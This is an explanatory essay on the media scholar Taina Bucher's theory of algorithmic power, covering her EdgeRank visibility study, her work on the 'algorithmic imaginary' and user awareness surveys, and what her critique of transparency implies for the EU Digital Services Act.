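# Taina Bucher on algorithmic power, and what it means for governing AI

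## How Bucher explains the power of algorithms

Taina Bucher is a professor of media studies at the University of Oslo who researches how algorithms shape everyday life, especially on social media. Bucher finished a doctorate at Oslo in 2012 and taught at the University of Copenhagen from 2013 to 2019, according to the University of Oslo's staff page, before returning to Oslo. Bucher's first book, *If... Then* (2018), presents a general theory of algorithmic power with case studies. The second, *Facebook* (2021), examines one platform's part in social interaction and public life, according to *Anarchitectures of the digital*, Networked Learning's programme note for a 2026 keynote by Bucher. Both books are relevant to governing AI because they address where a system's power lies, and any rule for a system presupposes some idea of that. Neither is about AI law or catastrophic risk, subjects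 on which Bucher has written little.

Bucher's field is critical algorithm studies, the research in the social sciences and humanities on how algorithms work within society, culture and politics. The name comes from Gillespie and Seaver, whose reading list for the field, last updated in December 2016, includes work from sociology, anthropology and law but leaves out most writing by computer scientists. Researchers in this field and computer scientists do not always mean the same thing by "algorithm". In an interview with Social Science Space (2018), Nick Seaver attributed this to their different purposes. A narrow, recipe-like definition helps a computer scientist who wants to estimate how efficiently a procedure will run on data of a certain kind. Most of the algorithms in *If... Then* belong to recommender systems, software that selects and ranks what each user sees, such as Facebook's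 news feed or the rows of films on Netflix. Bucher's purpose is to understand what happens to people's friendships, and to their picture of the world, when a company uses such software to mediate them.

### More than code

Textbooks define an algorithm as a finite series of steps, like a recipe, that turns an input into a desired output. Bucher accepts this definition but denies that it can explain why algorithms are powerful. In Bucher's relational account, what an algorithm is and does depends on its relations with people, data, companies and settings.

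Bucher's first premise is that an algorithm's written steps can't produce results on their own. A program also needs data in a suitable form, other software to translate the code, and machines to run it. In the anthropological essay *Algorithms and Automation*, a Moscow data scientist makes the same point: "A recipe—even a really good one—isn't a bakery." In machine learning, a computer derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer, so the examples matter as much as the procedure. Engineers must also decide beforehand what the computer should predict. For example, a company could define a relevant story as one the user is likely to click on or as one the user is likely to spend a long time reading, and the same technique would produce a different feed for each definition.

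The second premise is that an algorithm acts only within an arrangement of people, data and firms. *If... Then* gives the example of Google's flu tracker, which was meant to predict outbreaks from what people typed into the search engine. In early 2013 it emerged that the tracker had predicted more than double the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found. Part of the trouble was Google's autocomplete feature, which suggested search terms to users and so helped produce the searches that the tracker counted. Someone who studied the prediction formula alone could have missed this, since the fault lay in how the formula, autocomplete and the public interacted.

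Bucher draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that power exists only when somebody exercises it. Foucault used a ship to illustrate governing. Whoever governs the ship must look after the sailors, hull and cargo, and take account of the reefs and weather, by bringing all of these into relation with one another. On this model, algorithmic power is the capacity of algorithmic systems, together with the people around them, to shape what people see, know and do. Bucher does not treat this power as a property of the code, and writes that "this book is not going to argue that algorithms have power."

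From these two premises Bucher moves to a third, that we should ask when, how and for whom an algorithm matters rather than what it is. In *Neither Black nor Box*, the book's third chapter, Bucher (2018) adds that algorithms are not always important, and that their agency becomes important only in particular settings. It can also be hard in practice to say what an algorithm is. Netflix, for example, may try five to ten versions of an algorithm on different groups of users for two to six months at a time, so "the Netflix algorithm" does not refer to a single thing.

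This last step is the most open to dispute. Few engineers would reject the first two premises, but a person can accept both and still want to know what a given piece of software is, since that limits what it could do in any setting. Bucher partly concedes this. *If... Then* explicitly denies that algorithms are "nothing but relations", and its fourth chapter treats the Facebook news feed as a single thing with a logic one can describe.

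### Programmed sociality

Bucher calls the way platforms organise social life "programmed sociality", meaning that a platform's software and business model together condition how people form and maintain ties. The term goes back at least to a 2013 article on Facebook friendship in the University of Oslo's list of Bucher's publications. Bucher uses "programmed" in an older sense taken from the computer scientist John von Neumann, for whom to program meant to assemble and organise.

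Friendship is the main example in *If... Then*. Facebook immediately prompts new users to add friends and gives them a profile template with fixed fields, which the software needs in order to have comparable data about them. Birthday reminders bring users back to the site. According to Facebook's patent applications, which Bucher reads closely, better-connected users spend more time on the network, which gives the company more opportunities to show advertisements. One application describes a measure of closeness that can draw on how often two people have interacted in the last 30, 60 or 90 days, and a class of "top friends" whose information takes priority. In another, a "friend" can be a business. Patent applications are evidence of what a company's engineers had in mind, but not of what the company put into use, so these details are best read as a guide to Facebook's aims. In Bucher's account,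 people still choose their friends, but they choose among acquaintances whom the feed keeps in view, and they forget others.

Bucher calls algorithms political in the sense that any way of ranking or classifying things makes the world appear one way rather than another. Bucher gives the example of a bookshelf arranged by jacket colour. Someone who arranges their books this way will find it hard to locate a second book by an author they have just read, and may end up reading fewer books by the same author, even though every book is still on the shelf. Ranking matters more when the items are news. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, in Nieman Reports' *How News Flows on Social Media*, describes how a platform's ranking can spread a protest movement's message widely or bury it, and how activists rewrite their messages to suit the ranking.

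### EdgeRank and the threat of invisibility

Bucher's most detailed case came earlier. *Want to be on the top?* (Bucher, 2012) examined EdgeRank, the formula Facebook then used to order its news feed. In early 2011, the home page offered two lists of friends' activity. "Most Recent" was in chronological order, while "Top News", the default, used EdgeRank to pick the items Facebook considered most interesting. Facebook kept some of the formula's factors secret, and Bucher relied on a 2010 account in the technology press for the others.

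Facebook called each item, such as a photo or a status update, an object, and each interaction with it, such as a like or a comment, an edge. Every edge had three scores. Affinity measured how much the viewer had to do with the person behind the item. Weight depended on the kind of interaction, so that a comment presumably counted for more than a like. Time decay marked down whatever was old. Facebook multiplied the three and added up the results:

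score of a post = Σ (affinity × weight × time decay), summed over all its edges

Suppose a user could see either of two photos, one from Kari, a close friend, and one from Jonas, a distant acquaintance. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity, the photos' edges are all the same age.

| Post | Affinity | Edges and their weights | Time decay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kari's photo | 0.9 | 1 like (weight 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
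| Jonas's photo | 0.3 | 2 comments (weight 4 each), 3 likes (weight 1 each) | 0.5 | 0.3 × 11 × 0.5 = 1.65 |

Jonas's photo ranks first, although it is older and the user hardly knows him, because other people have reacted to it. If Facebook decided that a comment was worth no more than a like, his score would fall to 0.75 and Kari's photo would rank first, even though nobody had behaved differently. Under the original weights, a single comment from the user on Kari's photo would raise its score by 3.24, to 4.05. But the user has to see the photo before commenting on it. Bucher noticed that interaction makes a post more visible, which in turn leads to more interaction.

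To find out how many posts the formula left out, Bucher compared the two lists on a personal Facebook profile a couple of times a week in March and April 2011, taking screenshots of Top News and counting the posts in Most Recent by hand for the same period. On one randomly chosen day in April, Most Recent held 280 stories and Top News held 45, or 16 per cent as many. Top News also included stories that Facebook had composed itself, such as "X commented on Y's photo", which never appeared in Most Recent. After allowing for these, Bucher estimated that a post had about a 12 per cent chance of reaching Top News. For posts less than three hours old, the chance was between 40 and 50 per cent. In a separate sample of 42 posts, only three stories from friends had no likes or comments.

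Bucher reverses Foucault's well-known account of the Panopticon, a prison that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed with cells in a ring around a watchtower. The inmates can never tell whether a guard is looking, so they behave as if one always were. Permanent visibility threatens them all equally. On Facebook, Bucher argues, visibility is scarce and unequal, and users want it. They risk disappearing if they don't count as important enough to show, and visibility is their reward for taking part.

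Bucher argues that the threat of being invisible disciplines people much as the threat of being watched does, by leading them to regulate their own conduct. She sees several ways in which Facebook brought this about. Users who did not interact dropped out of sight. A feed full of stories with many comments made it look as if everyone commented. And because Facebook showed people popular posts, those posts became more popular still.

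The counts show fairly well that Top News left out most of what friends posted, but they are weaker evidence of what it favoured. The article gives no figure for how many posts in Most Recent had likes or comments. Without one, nobody can tell how far Facebook was selecting for interaction and how far people were reacting to what Facebook had already shown them. The same sample of 42 also included eleven stories from pages Bucher followed, none with more than one like, which fits poorly with the idea that posts needed interaction to be selected. The baseline is also uncertain, because the article does not state which setting of Most Recent Bucher used. In February 2011 Facebook had quietly changed the default to show only the friends and pages a user interacted with most. Bucher acknowledged that the study covered only one profile and that Facebook was changing quickly. Facebook merged the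 two lists in September 2011, before the article came out.

The threat is harder to document than the filtering. Marketers clearly felt it, since a small industry was already selling advice on how to get into the feed. But Bucher acknowledged that many ordinary users might not know the feed was ranked, and people can hardly adjust their behaviour to a danger they have not noticed. She later collected evidence from users on whether they do notice.

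Facebook replaced EdgeRank with machine learning long ago, so EdgeRank's particular criteria for ranking posts are out of date. A 2014 patent application that Bucher discusses in *If... Then* describes sorting users into sets, for example by demographic characteristics, and generating a separate ranking model for each set. Nobody could now work out the scores of two posts by hand. But there are still more posts than places at the top, and people at the company still choose what the models should predict.

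### Neither determinism nor neutrality

In *If... Then*, Bucher rejects outright technological determinism, the view that technology settles how society goes. Some of the earlier 2012 article does sound determinist, as when Bucher writes that Facebook's EdgeRank formula "creates subjects that endlessly modify their behaviour". But the same article locates the formula's power in its interrelationships with users, whose clicks and friendships supply all its data. A determinist should expect a ranking rule to have much the same effect wherever a company applies it, whereas Bucher expects the effect to vary with the setting. In the Scandinavian newsrooms Bucher studied for the book, algorithms seemed important at some moments and insignificant at others. This favours Bucher's expectation, though a study of one profile and a study of newsrooms do not make a controlled comparison.

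Bucher holds that an ordering is never neutral, because somebody has had to decide what goes first. She therefore also rejects the opposite view, that algorithms are neutral tools and only the people who use them are responsible for the good or harm that results. The neutral view fails in the case of Kari and Jonas, where changing one weight reversed the order of their photos while every user did exactly the same things as before. People who hold either of the two rival views look for a single culprit. Carrigan (2025), in *Social ontology matters for how we attribute causality in relation to emerging technologies*, highlights a passage in which Bucher complains that, in a public row over Facebook's Trending Topics, people kept blaming the bias on either the algorithm or the humans.

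### What reviewers objected to

In a largely admiring review, *Taina Bucher, If . . . Then*, Hao Cao (2019) complained that the book introduces more concepts than it uses. Programmed sociality opens the argument but barely appears in the case studies, so readers cannot tell how it relates to the threat of invisibility. Cao is right that the book should have explained this, though readers can work out the link from the first chapter. The chapter explains that the feed selects friends as well as stories, and a tie with a friend who never appears is likely to lapse. The threat of invisibility is then programmed sociality from the point of view of the person who might drop out. Cao also asked for cases from outside the West. Bucher's material for the later chapters consists of interviews with 35 social media users and 20 editors and managers at Scandinavian news organisations. Because everything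 in her account depends on the setting, her findings do not need to hold everywhere, but the account does need evidence from more settings than these.

In a review also titled *If … Then*, Declan McDowell-Naylor (2019) thought Bucher's book had too little on what algorithmic power means for democracies. The best reply is that Bucher ruled the subject out in the opening pages, setting aside parliaments, campaigns and elections in favour of politics in the wider sense of how the world is ordered. McDowell-Naylor also counted the small scale of the inquiry among the book's strengths, as a complement to sweeping theories of the digital economy. This excuses the omission, but readers who want to know whether feed ranking damages elections will still have to look elsewhere.

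*Taina Bucher on relational ontology and data* (2019), a blog post from the Data Smart Schools research project, raises a different worry. It discusses an incident that Bucher also covers, in which Google's photo app labelled two black people as gorillas, and raises the question of who should answer for this if agency belongs to a whole network of people and machines. Its suggestion, following Bucher, is to stop trying to locate agency and ask "when agency is mobilised and to what end". The computer scientist Paul Dourish has defended relational analysis more generally against the suspicion that it must "dissolve the algorithm in a sea of relations". He says the aim is to understand the algorithm alongside data, programs and professional practice, and that it remains an object one can study. That approach is useful in the photo case because it directs attention to specific things that people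 at Google did or failed to do, such as whose faces they included in the training data. However, a relational account can trace the contributions to a harm without settling which contributor must answer for it.

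## The algorithmic imaginary and the evidence from users

The EdgeRank study left open whether ordinary Facebook users knew that software ranked their feed and, if so, what they did about it. Bucher put these questions to users in *The algorithmic imaginary* (2016; often cited as 2017, the year it reached print). The article opens with Jessa, a journalist in New York who was sleeping on a slowly deflating air mattress when an advertisement for air mattresses appeared in her Facebook feed. Her boyfriend had been looking at mattresses on Amazon, but Bucher allows that the match may have been a coincidence. Jessa was perplexed enough to tweet, asking how the algorithm could have known.

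### What the term means

Bucher defines the algorithmic imaginary as "the way in which people imagine, perceive and experience algorithms", together with "what these imaginations make possible". She says explicitly that it is not a false belief. Someone's idea of how a feed works belongs to the imaginary whether it is accurate, mistaken or impossible to check, because the person may act on it. The imaginary also includes feelings, which Bucher approaches through affect, meaning the moods and intensities that an encounter produces and that move people to react. Jessa never saw Facebook's code, but in Bucher's view she did not need to, because people experience an algorithm as the moods and sensations it helps to bring about.

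Stories like Jessa's are therefore good evidence of what it is like to live with a personalised feed, but poor evidence of what the software did. If the advertisement was a coincidence, her story is not evidence of how Facebook chooses advertisements.

The case of Michael, a 21-year-old musician whom Bucher interviewed, shows how the algorithmic imaginary differs from related concepts. He knows that Facebook ranks posts, which researchers call algorithm awareness. He also has a folk theory, or informal explanation, that a post sinks unless it gets likes, comments or shares within about ten minutes. His algorithmic imaginary includes both, along with his frustration when a post fails and the posting habits he has built around his theory. Schellewald, Firth and Lin, in *Algorithmic imaginaries*, likewise find the concept distinctive for its attention to affect and emotion.

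Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim (2009) use "sociotechnical imaginary" to mean the "collectively imagined forms of social life and social order" that a nation's scientific and technological projects reflect. *Navigating the AI Hype* (Kuai, 2025) applies the term to China's ambition to become an AI superpower by 2030, and treats Bucher's algorithmic imaginary as a more specific version of it. The two ideas overlap, but Bucher's article does not cite Jasanoff, and it describes individuals trying to understand their own feeds. These people need not share a vision of society or agree about how Facebook works.

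### Twenty-five people who had noticed

From October 2014 to June 2015, Bucher searched Twitter every few weeks for phrases such as "Facebook algorithm", and for "algorithm" combined with words like "weird", "creepy" and "great". Bucher contacted 47 people whose tweets seemed personal rather than promotional, and 25 agreed to take part. They answered three or four questions by email, including what had prompted the tweet, how they thought the algorithm worked and whether knowing about it had changed how they used Facebook. At least 19 of the 25 lived in the United States or Canada. Bucher retells their answers as short scenes under six headings, from "profiling identity" to "ruined friendships".

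Bucher places Michael under "popularity game". He had just released an album and announced it on what he thought was the perfect day, using phrases like "wow!" to draw people in, but got only 35 plays and no downloads. Michael told Bucher he had got better at "playing Facebook's game", but he also suspected that Facebook showed only the posts people had paid to promote. Nora, a Canadian student, posted late on weekday evenings, though never on Fridays, and worried that her posts on less popular subjects would disappear. Bucher had earlier inferred the threat of invisibility from the design of EdgeRank, and here users describe it themselves. Their accounts partly answer the doubt about whether ordinary people noticed the ranking enough to adjust to it, by showing that some did.

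Another scene concerns Facebook's "year in review" feature, which in December 2014 showed Eric Meyer a picture of his daughter, who had died that year. Meyer was not one of the 25 participants, but two of them were reacting to news of the incident. Richard left Facebook because of it. Albert, who worked in advertising, said a person would have had the judgment to leave the picture out, even though the post had received a lot of attention. If Albert was right about why the software chose the picture, the feature was working as its designers intended, and an engineer checking it for errors might have found none. The harm became apparent only through Meyer's reaction. This is the article's best case for treating users' experience as evidence about a system.

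Bucher acknowledges that the study covers only 25 users and one company's algorithm, and offers the scenes as examples rather than a complete account. The way Bucher found the participants matters more than their small number, because all of them had already noticed the algorithm and cared enough to tweet about it. Bucher also searched for words like "creepy" and "great", which made strong feelings even more likely. The interviews can show what kinds of situations make people notice an algorithm, which is what Bucher wanted to know, but not how many people notice or whether most of those who do feel much about it.

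### How many people know

Bucher cites two studies from 2015 that seem to disagree about whether users know that Facebook curates their feeds. Eslami and colleagues studied 40 Facebook users and found that 25 of them (62.5 per cent) did not know. Some of these had wrongly attributed what appeared in their feed to the habits or intentions of their friends and family. Rader and Gray surveyed 464 people and found that 75 per cent did not think they saw everything their friends posted, while 8 per cent thought they did. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. People can be sure that they miss posts but blame themselves for not scrolling far enough, without suspecting that software selects what they see.

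Bucher later helped to measure awareness of algorithms across Norway. In the autumn of 2018, Gran, Booth and Bucher surveyed 1,624 people, weighting the answers to match the population by gender, age, region and education. According to *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware*, Grant's (2021) summary of their 2020 article, 41 per cent reported no awareness of algorithms and another 21 per cent reported low awareness. In the chapter *Kjennskap til algoritmer* ("Awareness of algorithms"), Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021) compared these answers with those of 1,558 people surveyed in 2016. The table gives the share of each group that reported no awareness.

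| Group | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 58.2% | 40.6% |
| Men | 53.0% | 33.5% |
| Women | 63.5% | 47.9% |
| Aged 15–29 | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| Aged 30–49 | 48.3% | 25.7% |
| Aged 50 and over | 77.5% | 59.7% |
| No higher education | 64.1% | 46.2% |
| Short higher education | 49.7% | 31.3% |
| Long higher education | 35.7% | 23.9% |

The survey doesn't explain the fall. Gran and colleagues suggest that the EU's new data protection rules and the Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook users' data, both in the news in the spring of 2018, may have drawn attention to the subject. They also point out that the questions used the word "algorithm", so people who knew about ranked feeds but not the word may have counted as unaware. The answers are also self-reported, so they note that some of the gap between men and women could come from men overstating what they know. Eder and Sehl, in *Being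 aware of algorithmic personalization?*, found the same differences by age and gender outside Norway, in a January 2021 survey of 3,030 people in Germany, France and the United Kingdom.

Norwegians who were aware of algorithms varied in their attitudes towards them. Gran and colleagues sorted the respondents into six types, including the "critical" (10 per cent of the sample) and the "affirmative" (12 per cent). The critical reported high or very high awareness, and 88 per cent of them disliked algorithm-driven advertisements. The affirmative mostly reported at least some awareness and were largely positive about advertisements, recommendations and ranked content.

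Gran and colleagues call awareness of algorithms a "meta-skill" because it can improve whatever else people do online, and they regard its uneven spread as a new digital divide. People without it may take their feed for a fair picture of the news, and they do not know how to change what appears at the top. This second disadvantage matters more if Bucher is right that users can shape the ranking.

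### From belief to ranking

The boldest claim in *The algorithmic imaginary* is that what people imagine about an algorithm helps to mould the algorithm itself. The argument has four steps:

1. People meet the feed and form beliefs and feelings about how it works.
2. They change what they post, like, click or hide.
3. Facebook records the changed behaviour as data.
4. The ranking software learns from the data and orders posts differently, so people meet a changed feed.

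In an interview with DigiLabour, Bucher said that it matters less whether the imaginaries are true, because "when enacted they become part of the truth". She is right that a belief can have effects even if it is false, but they may not be the effects the believer wants. Nora thought that a profile picture with other people in it would get fewer likes. If she was wrong, her theory changed her pictures without making her more popular.

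The interviews support the claim that people's beliefs about the algorithm affect their behaviour. Most participants had experimented with the system. Kate, who ran a Facebook page for parents in her neighbourhood, posted several pictures instead of one. Lucas, a quality assurance engineer, went out of his way to like and comment on posts his friends were passionate about, because he believed EdgeRank would give them more points for it. Jessa tried to confuse the algorithm by liking contradictory things. Bucher relied on the participants' own accounts, but there is now experimental evidence too. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites an online experiment in which people altered their engagement to influence what the system would recommend later. For example, a listener might skip a song they secretly enjoy for fear of getting too many like it.

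Knowledge does not always lead to action, though. *When knowing more means doing less* reports a May 2025 survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25, in which those who knew more about algorithms were less inclined to correct misinformation on social media. The article suggests they may have concluded that nothing they did would make a difference, but the survey did not measure this. Correcting misinformation also differs from training one's own feed. Still, resignation is a possible response to learning about an algorithm, and a sample of people who had bothered to tweet probably understated it.

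Few would dispute that Facebook records what its users do. The weak point in Bucher's argument is the last step, that this data changes the algorithm. She reasons that machine-learning software will change as its data change, and does not measure any ranking before and after. She also leaves unclear how much of the algorithm a user can change. Someone who hides posts may soon see fewer of the same kind, but that affects only their own feed. Changing what everybody else sees is much harder, since one person's clicks are a tiny part of the data the software learns from.

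A field experiment has since tested whether changed behaviour alters later recommendations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on a large Chinese short-video platform in spring 2022, for which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen group, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. The study compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but use in the first group rose by 14.75 per cent during the campaign and was still 3.6 per cent above the other group's eight weeks later. Over those eight weeks, the share of games in the first group's recommendations was about 4 per cent larger than in the other group's, and the share of books was about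 2 per cent smaller.

Luo and colleagues conclude that viewers' responses to the celebrities gave the system new information about their tastes. Once the platform removed the boost, it treated both groups alike, so a lasting difference between their feeds had to come from what the users had done. This is good evidence that users' behaviour changes their feeds, a step Bucher did not measure. But the platform prompted the change in behaviour, and the viewers were not acting on any theory of how the feed worked.

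In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) examined something closer to Lucas's habit of boosting his friends' posts. Of 100 users they surveyed, 32 had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds. Their mathematical model shows how this could work. A recommender predicts each user's unknown tastes from the strongest patterns in everybody's ratings, so it may miss the tastes of a small group altogether. If enough mainstream users rate one of the group's favourites highly, the pattern becomes strong enough for the system to detect, but if they overdo it, the system starts to misclassify them as members of the group.

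Fedorova and colleagues then simulated such a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. They took 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books and had each of them add a little-known book to their shelf, along with earlier work by little-known authors. Recommendations for the readers who liked those authors improved markedly, with little loss of accuracy overall. So users can in principle change what a system shows to others, but few real campaigns could hope for as much cooperation as the simulation needed. In the model, such a protest also benefits a platform that profits from engagement, because users have to interact more to carry it out.

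Taken together with the Norwegian figures, this suggests that users' power over the ranking is unequal. Everyone's clicks affect the ranking, but only those who know about it can click with it in mind, and they tend to be younger and better educated. Gran and colleagues also ask whether companies and governments will come to hold users responsible for the feeds they have helped to produce, on the principle that people get the infrastructure they deserve. That would be hardest on the 41 per cent who did not know they were helping to produce their feeds.

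### Chatbots and other generative AI

Researchers have since applied the concept to generative AI, software that produces text or images. Kuai interviewed 18 journalists at Chinese news organisations, who mostly saw AI as a practical tool for making newsrooms more efficient and denied that their own coverage was hype. Kuai argues that journalists' imaginaries help to shape the future of AI. If so, they do it by influencing what the public thinks about AI, whereas Bucher's users were supplying data to the system they had theories about. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) uses the term "synthetic imaginary", which draws partly on Bucher, for an artificial imaginary found in a language model's output rather than among its users.

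Studies of how ordinary people understand chatbots stay closer to Bucher's original question. Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, used focus groups to collect folk theories about how chatbots work. Lupton and Bailey-Charteris (2026), in *‘You can’t put the cat back in the bag once it’s out’*, studied Australian adults in mid-2025 and found that nearly all of them had experimented with generative AI. Plenty of users therefore have ideas about these systems, but it is less certain that those ideas feed back into the software, as Bucher argued for Facebook. A recommender can respond to a click almost at once, but the model behind a chatbot changes only when the company retrains it, and users' beliefs can affect it only if the company includes their conversations in the training data.

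## Transparency, accountability and the EU Digital Services Act

People who worry about how a ranking system affects them usually want the company to be transparent about how it works. Bucher thinks this effort is misdirected. In the 2016 chapter *Neither Black Nor Box*, Bucher called the image of algorithms as black boxes "somewhat of a distraction" from more pressing questions, and the matching chapter of *If... Then* develops the argument at length. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the 2022 regulation that sets duties for online platforms, is a good test of this argument because it combines disclosure rules with quite different measures.

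### The trouble with opening the box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose inner workings are hidden. Bucher traces the phrase to the Second World War, when it referred to actual black boxes of radar equipment. Anyone who captured an enemy's box had to deal with a self-destruct device inside. Critics of technology companies adopted the image, along with the assumption that the box contains one hidden thing and that seeing it would give us control.

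The big platforms don't run on a single algorithm. Netflix's engineers list at least eight behind its recommendations, including one that orders the whole catalogue for each member and another that builds each page. Facebook's feed has been described as the work of hundreds of smaller algorithms. If asked for "the algorithm", either company would first have to decide what to hand over. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Show me the algorithm* adds that a platform's code may run to tens of millions of lines, and that it is not clear which of them count as the algorithm. Companies also keep testing different versions on different users, so a description that is accurate for one user may be wrong for another, or for the same user a few months later.

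Bucher also suspects that companies sometimes find it useful not to know. The sociologist Linsey McGoey calls this a "strategic unknown". It is hard to blame an organisation for something nobody could have foreseen, and the excuse works best when it is the experts who don't know. The way people talk about machine learning makes such excuses easy to find. For example, a credit card company may be unable to say why its software flagged a particular purchase as suspicious. But engineers do know the general principles of these systems, and the teams who run them develop a sense of what will make them fail. Bucher compares understanding them to understanding how the University of Copenhagen works, which no one person can fully do either.

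This last argument also partly supports disclosure rules. If a company profits from its ignorance, a legal duty to find out and report, which is a kind of disclosure rule, would remove that excuse.

Bucher suggests several ways to study an algorithm without opening the black box. One comes from the cybernetics pioneer Ross Ashby, who advised engineers faced with a sealed device to vary what goes in and watch what comes out. The EdgeRank study worked roughly like this. Another is to interview users, and a third is to look at when people bring up "the algorithm" and what they gain by it. In September 2016, for example, the newspaper *Aftenposten* and Norway's prime minister accused Facebook's algorithms of censoring a famous war photograph of a naked girl. They expected the software to tell an award-winning picture from ordinary nudity, but Bucher points out that one would expect such a system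 to remove a picture of a naked girl. Seeing Facebook's code would have added little, because the dispute was about what the rule should be.

These routes also have limits. The EdgeRank study could show that Facebook left out most posts, but it could not show convincingly what Facebook favoured. Outsiders may also face legal obstacles. Bucher mentions researchers who had gone to a US federal court over rules that could stop them from collecting data to test for discrimination.

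In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. They dispute the idea that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and they list ten limitations of transparency. For example, disclosure achieves little if the people who receive it have no power to act, and a company can hide an important document among many unimportant ones. Bucher's main complaint is that there is no single hidden thing to find. Ananny and Crawford's objections would hold even if there were, so they are harder to answer with a better definition of "algorithm".

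### What courts and regulators need

The strongest reply is that nobody can enforce a rule against a company without evidence, and the company has most of it. Frank Pasquale, in *The Black Box Society* (2015), the book Bucher argues with most, says that we cannot even investigate a subject about which nothing is known. His example is Google. Unless we know how it ranks websites, we can't tell whether it is trying to help users or favouring its own business. Two search engines might produce the same page of results, one innocently and the other not. Ashby's method would never tell them apart, so a court would need internal records. The Council of Europe, in a publication on algorithmic transparency, likewise calls transparency a prerequisite for enforcing other rules on the use of algorithms.

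This reply seems to me right, but it does less damage to Bucher than it first appears.

Bucher grants that the calls for transparency "certainly hold merit", and Pasquale would accept inspection by a trusted auditor instead of full public disclosure. They differ over how much disclosure can achieve and what is worth disclosing. Bucher's own material suggests that the results of user experiments are worth disclosing. Netflix's engineers call theirs their "most important source of information for making product decisions", and a regulator who wanted to know what a feed does to people would probably learn more from such results than from the code.

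### Trending Topics and the question of who answers

In May 2016 the website Gizmodo reported that people were editing Facebook's Trending Topics, a list of popular news subjects that was supposed to come from a neutral algorithm. Facebook had hired journalism graduates to approve the topics its software picked and to write headlines for them. The graduates tended to lean left, and according to the news stories the list did too. Senator John Thune wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask, among other things, what Facebook would do to hold "the responsible individuals accountable".

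Bucher shows how many parties helped produce the list. Users supplied the clicks and posts that the software processed. Under company guidelines, the graduates labelled a topic a major story only if enough of ten named news outlets had put it on their front pages. Editors at established news organisations therefore influenced what counted as important on Facebook, probably without thinking about it. Thune assumed in his question that somebody could find the point where the bias came in. Facebook acted on much the same assumption when it dismissed the 26 graduates and promised a more automated process. That removed one group but left the engineers, managers and users in place. By early September, in the row over the war photograph, critics were blaming the algorithm.

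Bucher insists that somebody must answer for an algorithm's results, even though agency is spread over many people and much software, and writes that this messiness makes accountability "mandatory". "The algorithm did it" is no excuse, because developers can notice a biased result and correct it, and companies choose when to do so. Some participants also have more power than others. But Bucher also concludes that people and machines share responsibility, and offers no method for dividing it. For a regulator this is the weakest part of the account, because each party can pass a shared responsibility on to the next.

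The law has long been able to assign responsibility without a theory of where agency lies. An employer, for example, generally has to pay for harm that an employee does in the course of the job, and the injured person need not establish how far a manager or a badly written manual was also to blame. A statute can treat a platform similarly by naming the company that provides the service, setting out its duties, giving an authority the power to demand evidence, and setting a penalty. Under such a law, the provider of a list like Trending Topics would have to find out whether the list was distorting public debate and address any distortion, whether it came from the graduates, the guidelines or the clicks. The provider could use its own records to settle the question of individual fault internally.

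This arrangement makes the company answer for conduct it only partly controls. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by requiring reasonable efforts instead of a guaranteed result. They also have to accept that the arrangement overlooks the other participants, such as the ten news outlets. Bucher's work gives a reason to keep studying those participants, but not to excuse the company.

### Sorting the rules of the DSA

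Bucher appears to have written nothing about the DSA, so any judgment of the Act based on Bucher's argument is an inference. The closest existing work is *Outside the Black Box* (2024), in which the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen uses critical algorithm studies, though not Bucher's work in particular, to assess the Act's disclosure rules.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied in full since 17 February 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "very large" platforms, which have more than 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The provisions most relevant here fall into three groups, and audits and data access apply across all three.

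| Provision | What it requires | Kind of measure | Verdict from Bucher's argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 | Platforms explain the main parameters of their recommender systems | Disclosure | Weak |
| Article 38 | Very large platforms offer a version without profiling | User choice | Useful if people know of it and can keep it on |
| Articles 34 and 35 | Very large platforms assess and reduce systemic risks | Duty on the whole arrangement | Strong |
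| Article 37 | Outside auditors check very large platforms' compliance | Duty, checked through disclosure to auditors | Depends on what the auditors examine |
| Article 40 | Very large platforms give data to regulators and researchers | Disclosure of data | Strong, within limits |

Article 27 is closest to what Bucher criticises. It requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions, in plain language, which criteria matter most in deciding what they suggest, and why. Facebook could largely have met this requirement in 2011 by publishing a paragraph on affinity, weight and time decay. A user who read it would have understood EdgeRank better, but would still not have known how much the feed left out. Leerssen doubts that an explanation simple enough for everyone can say much about how a modern system works. Even far greater openness may not help. When X published its ranking code, which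 was much more than the DSA requires, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan commented that "releasing the code isn't that revealing".

Large-scale disclosure can also fall short. Platforms must send the Commission a statement of reasons whenever they remove or restrict a post, and by early 2024 the public database of these statements had more than 4 billion entries. But the entries do not link to the posts, so, as Leerssen points out, readers can see that a platform called something hate speech but cannot judge whether it was. This illustrates a worry Bucher takes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, that too much information can keep people from understanding.

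### Choosing a different feed

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer users, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. In Bucher's count from 2011, the two lists on one profile differed widely in length, which suggests that the choice of feed can make a large difference. The count does not show what most users would see today or whether they would prefer it.

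A feed that does not use profiling still favours some posts over others. If a platform shows posts in order of time, somebody who posts ten times a day takes up ten places and somebody who posts once takes up one. A list of the most popular items favours whatever is already popular. On Bucher's view that every ordering has a politics, Article 38 gives people a worthwhile choice between sets of priorities, but every option still ranks what they see.

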